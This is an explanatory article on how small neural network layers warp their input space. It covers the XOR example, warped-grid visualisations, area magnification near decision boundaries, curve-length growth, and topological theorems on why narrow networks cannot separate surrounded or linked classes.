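# Visualising how small neural networks transform their input space, and what this teaches about larger ones

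## What a network layer does to a space of inputs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. A training procedure repeatedly nudges the adjustable numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples with known answers. The trained network often works very well, but it is hard to understand because it may contain billions of numbers that no person chose.

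One way to understand such functions is to study very small ones. If a network takes only two numbers as input, each possible input is a point on a plane, which can be drawn on a page. We can colour each point by the network's output, or draw the plane before and after each step of the calculation and compare the drawings. To interpret these drawings, we need to know what a single step does.

### Points, layers and boundaries

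A network's input space has one axis for each input number, and each possible input is a point in it. An input of two numbers is a point on a plane. For example, the input (0, 1) is at zero on the first axis and one on the second. An input of three numbers is a point in ordinary space, and longer inputs have too many axes to draw. In Grosse's lecture notes, *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels is a point in a space with 784 axes.

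A layer takes each point to a new position, in two steps:

h = g(Wx + b)

A layer computes g(Wx + b), where x is the input. The first step, Wx + b, is an affine map, which multiplies x by a matrix of weights W and then adds a list of biases b. An affine map can rotate a space, stretch it, slide it or squash it flat, but a straight line stays straight or shrinks to a point. The second step applies the activation function g, a fixed nonlinear function, to each number separately. One common choice is tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes every number into the range between −1 and 1. Another is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as max(0, z) for each number z, which keeps positive values and sets the rest to zero.

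ReLU moves most of the space it acts on. Torralba, Isola and Freeman point out in *Neural Networks as Distribution Transformers* that on a plane it pushes every point outside the positive quadrant onto one of the axes. In a space with N axes, only 1/2ᴺ of the volume is positive in every coordinate and so stays where it was.

Each neuron in a layer has one row of W and one bias, and outputs one number. With two inputs, the equation w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0 describes a line on the plane. A ReLU neuron outputs zero on one side of its line, and on the other side its output increases in proportion to the distance from the line. The neurons' outputs for one input form that input's hidden representation, which is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. *Deep Feedforward Networks* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) explains that the earlier layers are called "hidden" because the training examples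 specify only what the last layer should output.

The width of a layer is its number of neurons, and the depth of a network is its number of layers. Grosse warns that people may call a network with one hidden layer a one-layer, two-layer or three-layer network, depending on whether they count the inputs and the outputs. Jurafsky and Martin, in *Neural Networks*, follow the usual convention of counting the output layer but not the inputs, which makes a network with one hidden layer a two-layer network.

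To sort inputs into two classes, the last layer typically computes one affine function of the final hidden representation and compares it with a threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the chosen class changes. Two classes are linearly separable if a straight line can divide them in two dimensions, a plane in three, or a hyperplane in more. The last layer can only divide its inputs this way, so the earlier layers have to make the classes linearly separable in the final hidden representation.

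Affine maps can't do this alone, however many of them one stacks. Put one after another and multiply out:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The right-hand side is one affine map, with matrix W₂W₁ and bias W₂b₁ + b₂. A hundred affine layers can be combined into one in the same way, two at a time, so the final boundary is as straight as a single layer's. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, ran random data through two such layers and through the single combined layer, and the outputs agreed to within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. A nonlinear activation function between the layers prevents them from being combined this way, because W₂ no longer multiplies W₁ directly.

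### XOR by hand

XOR, or "exclusive or", is the standard small problem that needs a bend. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Plotted on the plane, the four cases are the corners of a square, with the two cases that output 1 on one diagonal and the two that output 0 on the other.

Jurafsky and Martin credit Minsky and Papert (1969) with the proof that a single neuron cannot compute XOR. To separate the four cases with a straight line, an affine function would have to be above a threshold at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and below it at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The value of an affine function at the midpoint of a segment is the average of its values at the two ends, and both diagonals of the square have their midpoint at (1/2, 1/2). The function would therefore have to be both above and below the threshold at that point, which is impossible.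 Goodfellow and his co-authors show that a linear model fitted to the four cases by least squares outputs 0.5 everywhere.

Two hidden neurons are enough. The solution in *Deep Feedforward Networks* is

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

with class 1 wherever the output is above 1/2. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville chose these weights by hand and say that training would rarely land on such tidy whole numbers. Here is what happens to each case:

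| Input | After the affine map | After ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

Both neurons depend on the inputs only through their sum, s = x₁ + x₂, so the affine map sends the whole plane onto a single line, with each input landing at (s, s − 1). This already puts (0, 1) and (1, 0) on the same point. The four cases occupy three points along the line, in the order class 0, class 1, class 0. A single straight cut can't separate the middle point from the other two, so the problem is no easier at this stage.

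The layer then applies ReLU, which moves only one of the four cases, from (0, −1) to (0, 0). This is enough to put a corner in the line, so the three points now form a triangle and the straight line h₁ − 2h₂ = 1/2 separates (1, 0) from the other two.

Merging (0, 1) with (1, 0) doesn't by itself make the classes separable, so Jurafsky and Martin are a little misleading when they attribute the network's success to it. After the affine map, the two points have already merged, but a straight line still can't separate the classes. The merger is also unnecessary. If the first neuron is changed to ReLU(x₁ + 1.1x₂), (0, 1) lands at (1.1, 0) while (1, 0) stays at (1, 0), and the same straight line still separates the classes.

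In general, it does matter how a ReLU network brings points together. Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, distinguishes two mechanisms. The network may flatten a region of its input space or lay two separate regions over each other, which is a kind of folding. All the merging in the XOR network above is flattening.

### One function, two drawings

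There are two ways to draw what this network does. The first is to keep the input plane fixed and draw the decision boundary on it. The output depends only on s. It is 0 up to s = 0, rises to 1 at s = 1, and then falls as 2 − s. It equals 1/2 at s = 1/2 and s = 3/2, so the boundary is two parallel lines, x₁ + x₂ = 1/2 and x₁ + x₂ = 3/2. Class 1 is the diagonal band between them. The online course chapter *Breaking Through* draws this band for a network whose neurons jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so the band doesn't depend on using ReLU.

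In the second drawing the points move and the boundary stays straight. The affine map squashes the whole plane, not only the four corners, onto the line of points (s, s − 1). ReLU then sends every point with s below 0 to the origin, puts the stretch from s = 0 to s = 1 on the horizontal axis, and leaves the rest on a diagonal rising from (1, 0). The resulting path bends at (1, 0), and the straight line h₁ − 2h₂ = 1/2 crosses it twice, at (1/2, 0) and (3/2, 1/2). The inputs that land on these crossings are those with s = 1/2 and s = 3/2 respectively, which form the two parallel lines of the first drawing.

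In any network of this kind, an input x is on the decision boundary exactly when its hidden representation h(x) is on the straight boundary in hidden space. Collecting all the inputs that land on the straight boundary therefore gives the decision boundary in input space. Mathematicians call this pulling back. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes how, in deeper ReLU networks, a flat hyperplane at a later layer pulls back to a continuous surface in input space, made of flat pieces. As XOR shows, the surface can have more than one part.

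XOR is slightly unusual because its two boundary lines have no bends, which is a result of the two neurons' lines being parallel. The boundary does bend if the neurons are ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) and the straight cut is h₁ + h₂ = 1. On the input plane, this boundary comes in from the left at height 1, turns at (0, 1), runs diagonally down to (1, 0), and turns again to go straight down. It turns where it meets a neuron's line. Between turns, it stays within one linear region, an area of the input plane where the network acts as a single affine map.

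Birchfield visualised a trained network with four hidden neurons, using data in which a disk of points from one class sat inside a ring of points from the other. He drew the four neurons' lines over the data, where together they enclose the disk. He then plotted the hidden representations, reduced from four dimensions to two, and a line could nearly separate the classes. In the full four-dimensional space, a flat boundary classified every point correctly. None of five training runs with one hidden neuron got above 73.3% accuracy, while all five with four hidden neurons reached 100%.

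The two drawings describe the same function, but only the second depends on which weights compute it. In the XOR network, doubling the weights going into h₁ and halving the weight coming out leaves the output unchanged for every input, so the band stays where it was. But the hidden representations become (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 1), which makes the moving-points picture twice as wide.

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) compared networks by which inputs have similar hidden representations. They showed that networks with more neurons than they need can compute exactly the same function even when their patterns of similarity are almost uncorrelated, and that these patterns can match closely in networks that compute different functions. A drawing of how a network moves its input points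 therefore shows the effect of one particular set of weights, and it is risky to assume that other networks solve the problem the same way.

Networks that classify all four corners correctly can still compute different functions. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random weights and found six distinct solutions, which fall into two families that compute different functions. One alternative to the network above has the output ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which equals the distance between x₁ and x₂, so it is also right on all four cases with the threshold at 1/2. Its band runs along the other diagonal, with class 0 inside. At the centre of the square, (1/2, 1/2), the first network gives class 1 and the alternative gives class 0.

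### A question about networks and a question about learners

All of this is exact and concerns networks small enough to draw. Two questions follow, and they are easy to confuse.

One question is whether larger networks do what the small pictures show. The pullback argument holds at any size, but it leaves open what shapes training produces in a space with hundreds or thousands of axes. Only measurements on larger networks can settle that. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, for example, Paiton, Schultheiss and Kümmerer (2026) measured how far the boundary lies from an input and how sharply it curves, working directly in the high-dimensional input space. The training method affected both quantities much more than the network's design or test accuracy did. The XOR band could not have revealed this, because its weights didn't come from training.

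The other question is whether people who learn from the pictures reason better about larger models. This is a question of learning transfer, which is when a learner uses something learned on one kind of problem to solve a different kind. To answer it, researchers would have to test learners. They could show the pictures to some students, teach others in another way, and then ask both groups about a network that neither has seen. Olah (2014) makes a claim of this sort in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* when he writes that visualising small networks gives "deeper intuition", but he does not test it on readers.

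Showing that large networks behave like small ones is no evidence that the pictures help students make predictions, and vice versa. Large networks might bend their boundaries just as small ones do, and students might still enjoy the animation without being able to predict anything afterwards. Or students might improve because the pictures taught them one sound general fact, such as that stacked affine maps collapse into one, even though much else in the pictures doesn't carry over to large networks. The worst case is a picture that teaches well but is wrong about large networks, because students would become more confident and less accurate. The two questions are connected, though, because nobody can mark a student's prediction about a large network until someone has measured the network.

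## Drawing the input grid as each layer moves it

Following four points and a couple of lines by hand was enough for the XOR network, but a computer can follow thousands of points at once through a trained network. The usual method is to cover the input plane with a grid and redraw the grid after each layer has moved it.

### The procedure

1. Choose a window on the input plane, such as the square from −1 to 1 on both axes. Lay horizontal and vertical lines across it, and place many points along each line.
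2. Add the data points and colour them by class.
3. Pass every point, from the grid and from the data, through the first k layers.
4. Plot each point at its hidden representation, and join each grid point to its neighbours on the same line.
5. Repeat for each k, starting from k = 0, which is the input plane itself.
6. On the picture of the last hidden layer, draw the straight line that the output layer uses to divide the classes.

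The programming tutorial *Visualizing the Learning of a Neural Network Geometrically* gives Python code for drawing the transformed grid. The grid has 21 lines in each direction with 100 points on each line, or 4,200 points in all. The code finds the dividing line from the final neuron's weights.

We need to plot many points on each grid line because a layer can bend it. Suppose a layer outputs ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and consider the straight segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). The layer moves its ends to (0, 1) and (1, 0) and its midpoint to the origin, and the whole segment becomes an L-shape along the two axes. If we plotted only the two ends and joined them, we would draw a diagonal line that meets the L-shape only at its ends.

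The grid shows what happens between the data points, which a plot of the data alone leaves out, but it gives equal space to parts of the plane where no data falls. Torralba and colleagues point out that a network's action can look very different on the data it actually receives, so it's best to draw both the grid and the data.

### Animating a single layer

The procedure gives one still picture per layer, and it can be hard to see how one turns into the next. In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, Olah fills the gap with an animation of a tanh layer, tanh(Wx + b), that applies the matrix, the shift and the activation function gradually and in turn. In each stage, x is the point's position when the stage begins and t runs from 0 to 1:

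- Matrix: x moves to p(t)x, where p(t) is a path of matrices from the identity matrix, which moves nothing, to W.
- Shift: x moves to x + tb.
- Activation function: x moves to (1 − t)x + t·tanh(x).

The last formula moves each coordinate steadily from its old value to its new one. A coordinate that starts at 2, for example, is at 1.48 halfway through and ends at 0.96.

The same kind of steady slide can misrepresent the matrix stage. Suppose W rotates the plane by 180°, sending every x to −x. Halfway through a steady slide, every point would be at the origin, so the animation would show the plane collapsing to a point and expanding again, although W doesn't flatten anything. Olah avoids this by keeping every matrix on the path invertible. In this example, p(t) could rotate the plane gradually.

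Such a path exists if the determinant of W is positive. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix is the factor by which it multiplies areas, with a minus sign if it also flips the plane over. If the determinant is negative, Olah swaps two hidden neurons, which makes it positive. If it is zero, as in the XOR network, there is no such path, because W itself flattens the plane.

The in-between frames, such as the one at t = 0.5, help viewers follow the movement, but no neuron outputs the values they show. The frames also depend on the animator's choices, such as whether to rotate the plane clockwise or anticlockwise to reach the same W.

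With ReLU, the in-between frames can be misleading, because the third formula then leaves positive coordinates unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − t. At t = 0.9, coordinates of −1 and −2 have moved to −0.1 and −0.2, and they meet at zero only in the last frame. The viewer sees a gentle squeeze, but the layer erases the difference between the two points.

The tutorial's animation of training, by contrast, redraws the same hidden layer after each pass through the training data, so every frame shows a real network with the weights it had at that moment.

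Olah also animates whole networks. One has four hidden layers and classifies points from two slightly tangled spirals. Its layers gradually pull the spirals apart until a straight line separates them. Another network, also with several hidden layers, fails on two spirals that are more tangled.

The task may still be possible despite this failure. Olah says that low-dimensional networks can separate spirals in principle, though doing so may be very challenging in practice, and that wider networks would make such tasks quite easy. The animation shows where this network left the spirals tangled. We would have to train more networks to find out whether other weights would have worked.

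Olah recommends trying this in ConvNetJS, a browser demo by Andrej Karpathy. As a small network trains, the left side of the demo shows the network's predictions across the input plane, with the data points on top. The right side shows the warped grid for the layer the user selects. Users can click to add or remove data points, or edit the code that defines the network, and see how both pictures change. The demo helped inspire TensorFlow Playground, a later browser tool for experimenting with small networks.

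### Squashing and flattening

The warped grid looks very different depending on the activation function. In *Problem Motivation, Linear Algebra, and Visualization*, Canziani draws the map tanh(sx), which multiplies both coordinates by s and then applies tanh. This squeezes the whole plane into the square from −1 to 1. Many more points are close to the edge with s = 5 than with s = 1. Canziani says that pushing points to the edge spreads them out, which helps to classify them. Points initially near the centre do spread out, but those initially far from it end up crowded together against the sides.

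Tanh never maps two different points to the same place, however crowded they get. With s = 2, the points (3, 3) and (4, 4) land about 0.00001 apart on each axis. They would look like one dot on any screen, but a later layer with large enough weights could still separate them.

A ReLU layer with two neurons merges points. The affine map first sends each point to some (z₁, z₂). If only z₁ is negative, ReLU then moves the point horizontally to (0, z₂), and if only z₂ is negative, it moves the point vertically to (z₁, 0). If both are negative, the point moves to the origin. The layer flattens two quadrants onto the axes and a third onto a single point. For example, (−1, 0.5) and (−3, 0.5) both land at (0, 0.5). If they belong to different classes, no later layer can separate them.

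This makes ReLU pictures harder to read, because a single dot at the origin may stand for a quarter of the plane. Torralba and colleagues therefore stack the pictures of successive layers in a three-dimensional view and use dotted lines to connect each data point's positions from one layer to the next. Lines that meet at the same spot show which points have merged. They draw the stack at four moments during training, and by the last one the two classes have moved towards opposite corners of the output.

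### Measuring the change in area

We can also measure how much a layer stretches the grid at any point. The Jacobian of a map is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j increases. Very close to a point, the map approximately multiplies small displacements by its Jacobian there, so the absolute value of the determinant is the factor by which the map scales a tiny area.

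For a layer with two inputs and two neurons, the determinant is

det J = g′(z₁) · g′(z₂) · det W

where z = Wx + b and g′ is the slope of the activation function. The slope of tanh at z is 1 − tanh²(z), which is 1 at zero and falls quickly on either side. For the map tanh(2x), this gives:

| Input | Lands at | Stretch along first axis | Stretch along second axis | Area factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
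| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.76, 0.76) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0) | (0.96, 0) | 0.14 | 2 | 0.28 |
| (1, 1) | (0.96, 0.96) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

These numbers match the changes in area of real grid cells. A cell 0.1 wide centred on the origin grows to 3.97 times its original area, and one centred on (1, 1) shrinks to 0.0202 times its original area.

An area factor can hide stretching in one direction, as the third row shows. Near (1, 0), the map shrinks distances along the first coordinate to about a seventh but doubles them along the second, so the area falls even though two points that differ only in their second coordinate move further apart.

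For ReLU, the slope is either 0 or 1, so the area factor is |det W| where both neurons are active and zero everywhere else. In a network with two neurons in every layer, the factors of successive layers multiply. Two tanh(2x) layers therefore enlarge areas at the origin 16 times. If any layer's factor is zero for a given input, the whole network's factor is zero for that input.

Area factors are hard to compare between networks. The rescaling that made the XOR picture twice as wide would also double the area factor of a two-neuron layer without changing the network's output. It's safer to compare different places within one network.

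### Training enlarges areas near decision boundaries

Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) made this kind of comparison in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*. They took the idea from Amari and Wu, who had improved an older type of classifier around 1999 by deliberately stretching the space near its decision boundary. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues asked whether ordinary training alone leads neural networks to do the same.

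Most of their networks have more neurons than inputs. A layer of 20 neurons turns the input plane into a curved surface in a space with 20 axes, and the Jacobian is then no longer square, so it has no determinant. The area factor becomes √det(JᵀJ), which equals the size of det J when there are two neurons. For one hidden layer acting on two inputs, they show that, apart from a constant that depends on the width,

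det(JᵀJ) = Σ (g′(zⱼ) · g′(zₖ) · Mⱼₖ)²

where the sum runs over every pair of neurons j and k, and Mⱼₖ is the determinant of the 2 × 2 matrix formed by their weights. A pair contributes a lot only if both neurons are on a steep part of their activation function and their lines point in clearly different directions. An S-shaped function is steepest along the neuron's own line, where z = 0. Areas therefore grow most where several neurons' lines cross or pass close to each other.

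The formula doesn't imply that these places will be near the decision boundary. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues prove that in an extremely wide layer with random weights, the area factor depends only on distance from the origin, so any enlargement along the boundary has to come from training.

They first trained networks on points separated by a wave-shaped curve, with one hidden layer of 5, 20 or 250 neurons. At the start of training, the areas that the networks enlarged most had no clear relation to the curve. By the end, these areas were near the boundary at every width, although the network with 5 neurons only roughly captured the wave. A network with three hidden layers of eight neurons showed the same pattern in each layer, with greater contrast between enlarged and shrunken areas in the later layers.

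They then tested much larger networks, including ResNet-34, a standard image classifier that they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The input space has 3,072 dimensions and can't be drawn, so they blended pairs of photographs, such as a horse and a frog, pixel by pixel and measured the enlargement along the way. The network's last hidden layer has only 512 neurons and so must flatten many directions, which they left out of the measurement. The enlargement was greatest near the point where the predicted class changed. It also appeared near boundaries that the network had put in the wrong place, but not between three correctly classified images of the same class. This suggests that the enlargement follows the network's own boundaries and isn't just a side effect of blending images.

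Most of the ResNet tests used a smooth activation function, because the theory requires one, but a ReLU version behaved similarly. Among methods that train without class labels, Barlow Twins enlarged regions near the boundaries of a simple classifier fitted afterwards, but SimCLR produced no clear pattern. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues suspect that ordinary distances are a poor measure for SimCLR because it rescales its hidden representations.

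The main weakness of the image results is that they come from lines and flat slices through a huge space, and most of the blended images look like nothing a camera would produce. As a partial check, the researchers tested more realistic ambiguous digits generated by computer, and found that the area factor was larger on average for these than for clean digits. They leave open whether enlargement helps a network classify new images. Enlargement could even do harm by making the network too sensitive to small input changes.

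Later work by Paiton and colleagues relies less on small slices, but it measures the boundary rather than the enlargement around it. As they searched larger and larger subspaces, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, while the boundary's curvature stayed consistent. It is still unclear whether the enlargement is equally consistent away from the slices.

### How a curve lengthens from layer to layer

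Lengths can change very differently from areas. The affine map in the XOR network flattens the plane onto a line, so its area factor is zero everywhere. Yet the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) doubles in length, from √2 to 2√2.

Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, used length to measure how complicated a network's function is. They pass a curve in input space, such as an arc joining two images, through the network and measure its length after each layer. One can do this by placing many points along the curve and adding up the distances between neighbours, as for a line of the warped grid. This works for layers of any width because it doesn't require a picture.

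Their best-known claim is that, in networks with random weights, the expected length of the curve grows exponentially with depth. For tanh networks, *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) supports this when the random weights are large enough, and shows that width can't have the same effect. As the input goes once around a circle, each tanh neuron's output can rise and fall only once, over a range of at most 2, so a single hidden layer of N neurons can produce a curve no longer than 4N. Distances in a space with N axes already grow with √N, and relative to them the curve's length grows no faster than the square root of the width.

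For ReLU networks, the claim is wrong under the usual starting weights. In *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021) found that the published formula was missing a factor of 2, which its authors confirmed. The formula gives a lower bound on a curve's expected length. For wide layers with the usual starting weights, the printed version multiplies this bound by about √2 per layer, so the expected length after ten layers would be at least 32 times the original. With the missing 2 restored, the bound is multiplied by about √2/2 per layer. After ten layers it guarantees only 1/32 of the original length, so it doesn't show that the curve grows.

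Hanin and colleagues then calculated the expected length. If the network has as many outputs as inputs, the average length shrinks slightly with depth. Ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each reduce it by about 6%, apart from a constant factor close to 1. They proved similar upper limits for areas and volumes. With larger weights, the length grows exponentially. Multiplying every weight and bias by c multiplies the length by c once for each layer, so even a small increase compounds in a deep network.

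This correction applies only to untrained networks. Raghu and colleagues also trained an image network on CIFAR-10 from the standard starting weights. Before training, its curves didn't grow exponentially with depth, which fits the later proof. As the weights grew during training, they came to grow exponentially, except at a few layers that reduce the number of values. In this network, the stretching therefore came from training and not from depth alone. Training on handwritten digits also lengthened the curves. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network, kept them shorter.

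### Why the layers must be narrow

Area factors and curve lengths can be calculated for layers of any width, but the warped grid can be drawn in full only if each layer has two or three neurons. In his later post *Visualizing Representations*, Olah says that with such networks "we can just look", but that neural networks are usually larger.

One way around the limit is to add a narrow layer just for plotting. To classify points from a five-armed spiral, Canziani uses a hidden layer of 100 neurons followed by a layer of two, which he can plot. The plot is exact for the two-neuron layer and shows the five arms pulled apart, but most of the separation may have happened in the 100-neuron layer, which it doesn't show. ConvNetJS instead plots two neurons of a wide layer at a time and lets the user cycle through them. Two points that seem to coincide in one of these views may be far apart along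 another neuron's axis. Projections, which flatten all of a layer's axes into one picture, lose distances in a similar way.

Making every layer narrow enough to draw can also stop the network from solving the problem. The data in *Visualizing the Learning of a Neural Network Geometrically* is one circle of points inside another. A network with two hidden layers of two neurons each bent the grid into a boomerang shape but never fully separated the circles, as one would expect from Olah's theorem about narrow layers. When the first hidden layer had three neurons, still few enough to draw, the network separated them easily.

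## Arrangements of data that narrow networks cannot separate

When a network with two neurons per layer fails to separate two circles, the right weights might be hard to find or might not exist, and we can't learn which from more training runs. For tanh networks, Olah answers the question in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* with a proof that builds on the warped grid. A tanh layer with two inputs and two neurons can stretch and squeeze the plane, but it can't tear it or lay one part over another unless its matrix flattens the plane. A class surrounded by another therefore stays surrounded.

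### Tanh layers with invertible matrices

A homeomorphism is a continuous map with a continuous inverse. It can't merge two points, because the inverse would have to send the merged point back to two places. Topology is the study of properties that homeomorphisms leave unchanged, such as how many separate pieces and holes a shape has.

Take a layer tanh(Wx + b) with as many neurons as inputs, and suppose that W is invertible. Each of its three steps is a homeomorphism:

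1. Multiplying by W is continuous, and multiplying by W⁻¹ undoes it.
2. Adding b is continuous, and subtracting b undoes it.
3. Tanh is continuous and always increasing, so it never gives two numbers the same output. Its inverse, artanh, is continuous between −1 and 1.

The formula x = W⁻¹(artanh(h) − b) therefore recovers the input from the hidden representation h. Any number of such layers in a row can be inverted in the same way. Because tanh never reaches −1 or 1, a two-neuron layer maps the plane onto the inside of a square. The argument still holds, since the next layer only has to be invertible on the points it receives.

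### A disc inside a ring

Olah's example has two classes on the plane. Class A is a disc of points less than 1/3 from the origin, and class B is a ring of points between 2/3 and 1 from it. He claims that a network of any depth needs at least one layer with three or more neurons to classify both perfectly.

Suppose first that every matrix is invertible. The circle of radius 5/6 lies in the ring, and the layers turn it into a closed loop. The centre of the disc lands at a point p inside this loop. The line through p parallel to the output layer's straight boundary goes to infinity in both directions, so it must cross the loop. The crossing point belongs to class B and p belongs to class A, but both are on the same side of the boundary, so the network must get one of them wrong.

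If a matrix is singular (has determinant zero), the layer isn't a homeomorphism. Olah argues briefly that the layer then collapses the data along an axis and mixes the classes. This is correct. A singular matrix squashes the plane along some direction, so the layer sends all the points on a line in that direction to the same point. At the first layer with a singular matrix, p is still inside the loop, so the line through p in the squashed direction crosses the loop. The layer therefore merges p with a point of class B, and no later layer can separate them. The argument also covers a layer with one neuron, which is equivalent to a two-neuron layer with a row of zeros.

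Olah trained a network with one hidden layer of two neurons on this data, and its accuracy stalled at about 80%. The proof rules out only perfect accuracy, and Olah points out that a network can stretch the tangled part of the data very thin, so that it misclassifies few points.

With a third neuron, his network separated the classes easily. We can also build such a network by hand from three ReLU neurons with no biases, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point in directions 120° apart. The sum of their outputs at distance r from the origin is between 0.86r and r, depending on the direction. It is therefore below 0.34 everywhere in the disc and above 0.57 everywhere in the ring, so a threshold of 0.45 separates them. The decision boundary on the input plane is a regular hexagon.

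### Why ReLU needs its own argument

Olah's theorem does not cover ReLU, which has no inverse because it sends every negative number to zero. The theorem therefore does not rule out ReLU separating the disc from the ring by merging points within the ring.

Johnson (2018) closed this gap in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* with a theorem about level sets, the sets of inputs that give a particular output. A decision boundary is one example. If a network has at least two inputs and no hidden layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of every level set extends to infinity, and the network can't closely approximate a function for which this isn't true. Such a network therefore can't separate the disc from the ring, because the boundary between them would have a piece trapped inside the ring.

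The proof has three steps:

1. Replace ReLU with a function that is almost the same but slopes very slightly on the negative side, so that it never gives two numbers the same output. Adjust any singular matrix slightly to make it invertible. Both changes can be as small as we like.
2. The hidden layers of the adjusted network are now one-to-one, and they map the plane onto an open region, which is one that doesn't include its own edge. The output layer's boundary is a straight line. The part of the line inside the region has no endpoints there, so it pulls back to curves that run off to infinity.
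3. Show that this property survives when the adjustments shrink to zero.

Johnson also tried the disc-and-ring problem in TensorFlow Playground. With six hidden layers of two neurons each, the most layers the tool allows, the boundary curved most of the way around the inner class but left a narrow neck leading out of the picture. One hidden layer of three neurons produced a closed boundary shaped like a rounded triangle.

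The theorem applies only if each layer receives nothing but the previous layer's output. Johnson cites Rojas's earlier result that networks with one neuron per layer can separate any two discrete sets of points if every neuron also receives the original input.

### Linked rings and the linking number

Olah thinks it unlikely that one class of photographs completely surrounds another. He considers links more plausible, at least higher-dimensional ones. Two rings in three-dimensional space can be linked like the rings of a chain without one surrounding the other. He argues that networks with three neurons per layer can't separate them either.

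The linking number measures this kind of tangle. Choose a direction of travel around each ring, and stretch a surface across the first ring like the skin of a drum. Then count how many times the second ring passes through the surface, adding 1 for each pass in one direction and subtracting 1 for each pass in the other. For example, take these two rings:

- First ring: (cos t, sin t, 0)
- Second ring: (0, 1 + cos s, sin s)

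The first ring is a flat circle around the origin. The second ring crosses the first ring's plane at the origin, which is inside the circle, and at (0, 2, 0), which is outside. It therefore passes through the disc inside the first ring once, so the linking number is 1 or −1, depending on the direction chosen around each ring.

The linking number is always a whole number, so it stays the same when we deform the rings continuously, unless they touch. If a flat plane separates two rings, we can shrink each ring to a point on its own side without the rings touching, so their linking number must be 0. A network therefore has to change the linking number from 1 to 0 before its output layer can separate the classes.

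Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, proved that many networks can't do this. Suppose that two closed shapes in a d-dimensional space have a linking number other than 0, and that the network has d neurons in each layer. If its activation function is continuous and monotone, meaning that it never changes between rising and falling, then no choice of weights makes the shapes linearly separable at any depth. This covers ReLU, tanh and sigmoid. The proof considers what each part of a layer can do:

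- An invertible affine map is a homeomorphism of the whole space, so it can change only the sign of the linking number.
- For an increasing or flat activation function g, slide every point x steadily to g(x), as in the gradual animation of a layer. If one point has a smaller first coordinate than another, say, it keeps the smaller one until the last instant, because g never reverses their order. The shapes can therefore touch only at the very end. If they do, the layer has merged points from different classes. If they don't, the linking number hasn't changed. A decreasing function works the same way, apart from possible changes of sign.
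- If a matrix is singular, there is a direction in which moving an input makes no difference to the layer's output. Suppose the layer keeps the shapes apart. We can then slide one of them in this direction without it ever touching the other, because any two points that met would have the same output. Once it is far enough away, a flat boundary separates the shapes, so their linking number must have been 0 all along. A singular matrix therefore always merges points from linked classes.

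ReLU's ability to merge points doesn't help a narrow network separate this data, because ReLU can't carry one point past another. The disc and ring are the two-dimensional case of the theorem, where the linking number is the number of times a loop winds around a point.

Yang (2025), in *Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks*, reached much the same conclusion by moving negative coordinates towards zero at a rate proportional to their size. The proof that ReLU qualifies is flawed because it rescales time in a way that breaks the definition it relies on. The flaw looks repairable, since points that move this way never meet in finite time.

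### Folding as a way out

The absolute value function |x| is not monotone, because it falls until zero and then rises. It folds the negative half of a line onto the positive half, which makes it many-to-one, and it can reverse the order of two points. For example, it sends −2 and 1 to 2 and 1.

Two absolute-value neurons solve the disc-and-ring problem. If they output |x₁| and |x₂|, the sum of the outputs is below 0.48 throughout the disc and above 0.66 throughout the ring. Three per layer can also free the linked rings, as a slightly shortened version of Ren and Lim's construction shows:

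1. Replace each coordinate with its absolute value.
2. Replace the second coordinate y with 1 − y, and take absolute values again.

The first ring is now at (|cos t|, 1 − |sin t|, 0) and the second at (0, |cos s|, |sin s|). The second coordinate plus the third minus the first is never above 0 on the first ring and never below 1 on the second, so a plane separates them.

Most networks don't use absolute values, but several common components can produce a similar fold:

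- **Residual connections** add a layer's input to its output. If the layer computes 2·ReLU(−x), the total is x + 2·ReLU(−x), which equals |x|.
- **Some newer activation functions**, such as GELU and Swish, resemble ReLU but dip slightly below zero before they rise. An affine map can place the data around the dip, which then acts as a fold.
- **Attention**, the part of a transformer that mixes information from different positions in a text, can approximate |x| near zero. Ren and Lim show this with hand-picked weights in a simplified transformer that receives each coordinate twice. This doesn't show that trained transformers use attention to fold.

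A wider ReLU layer can also fold, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but this takes two neurons for one coordinate.

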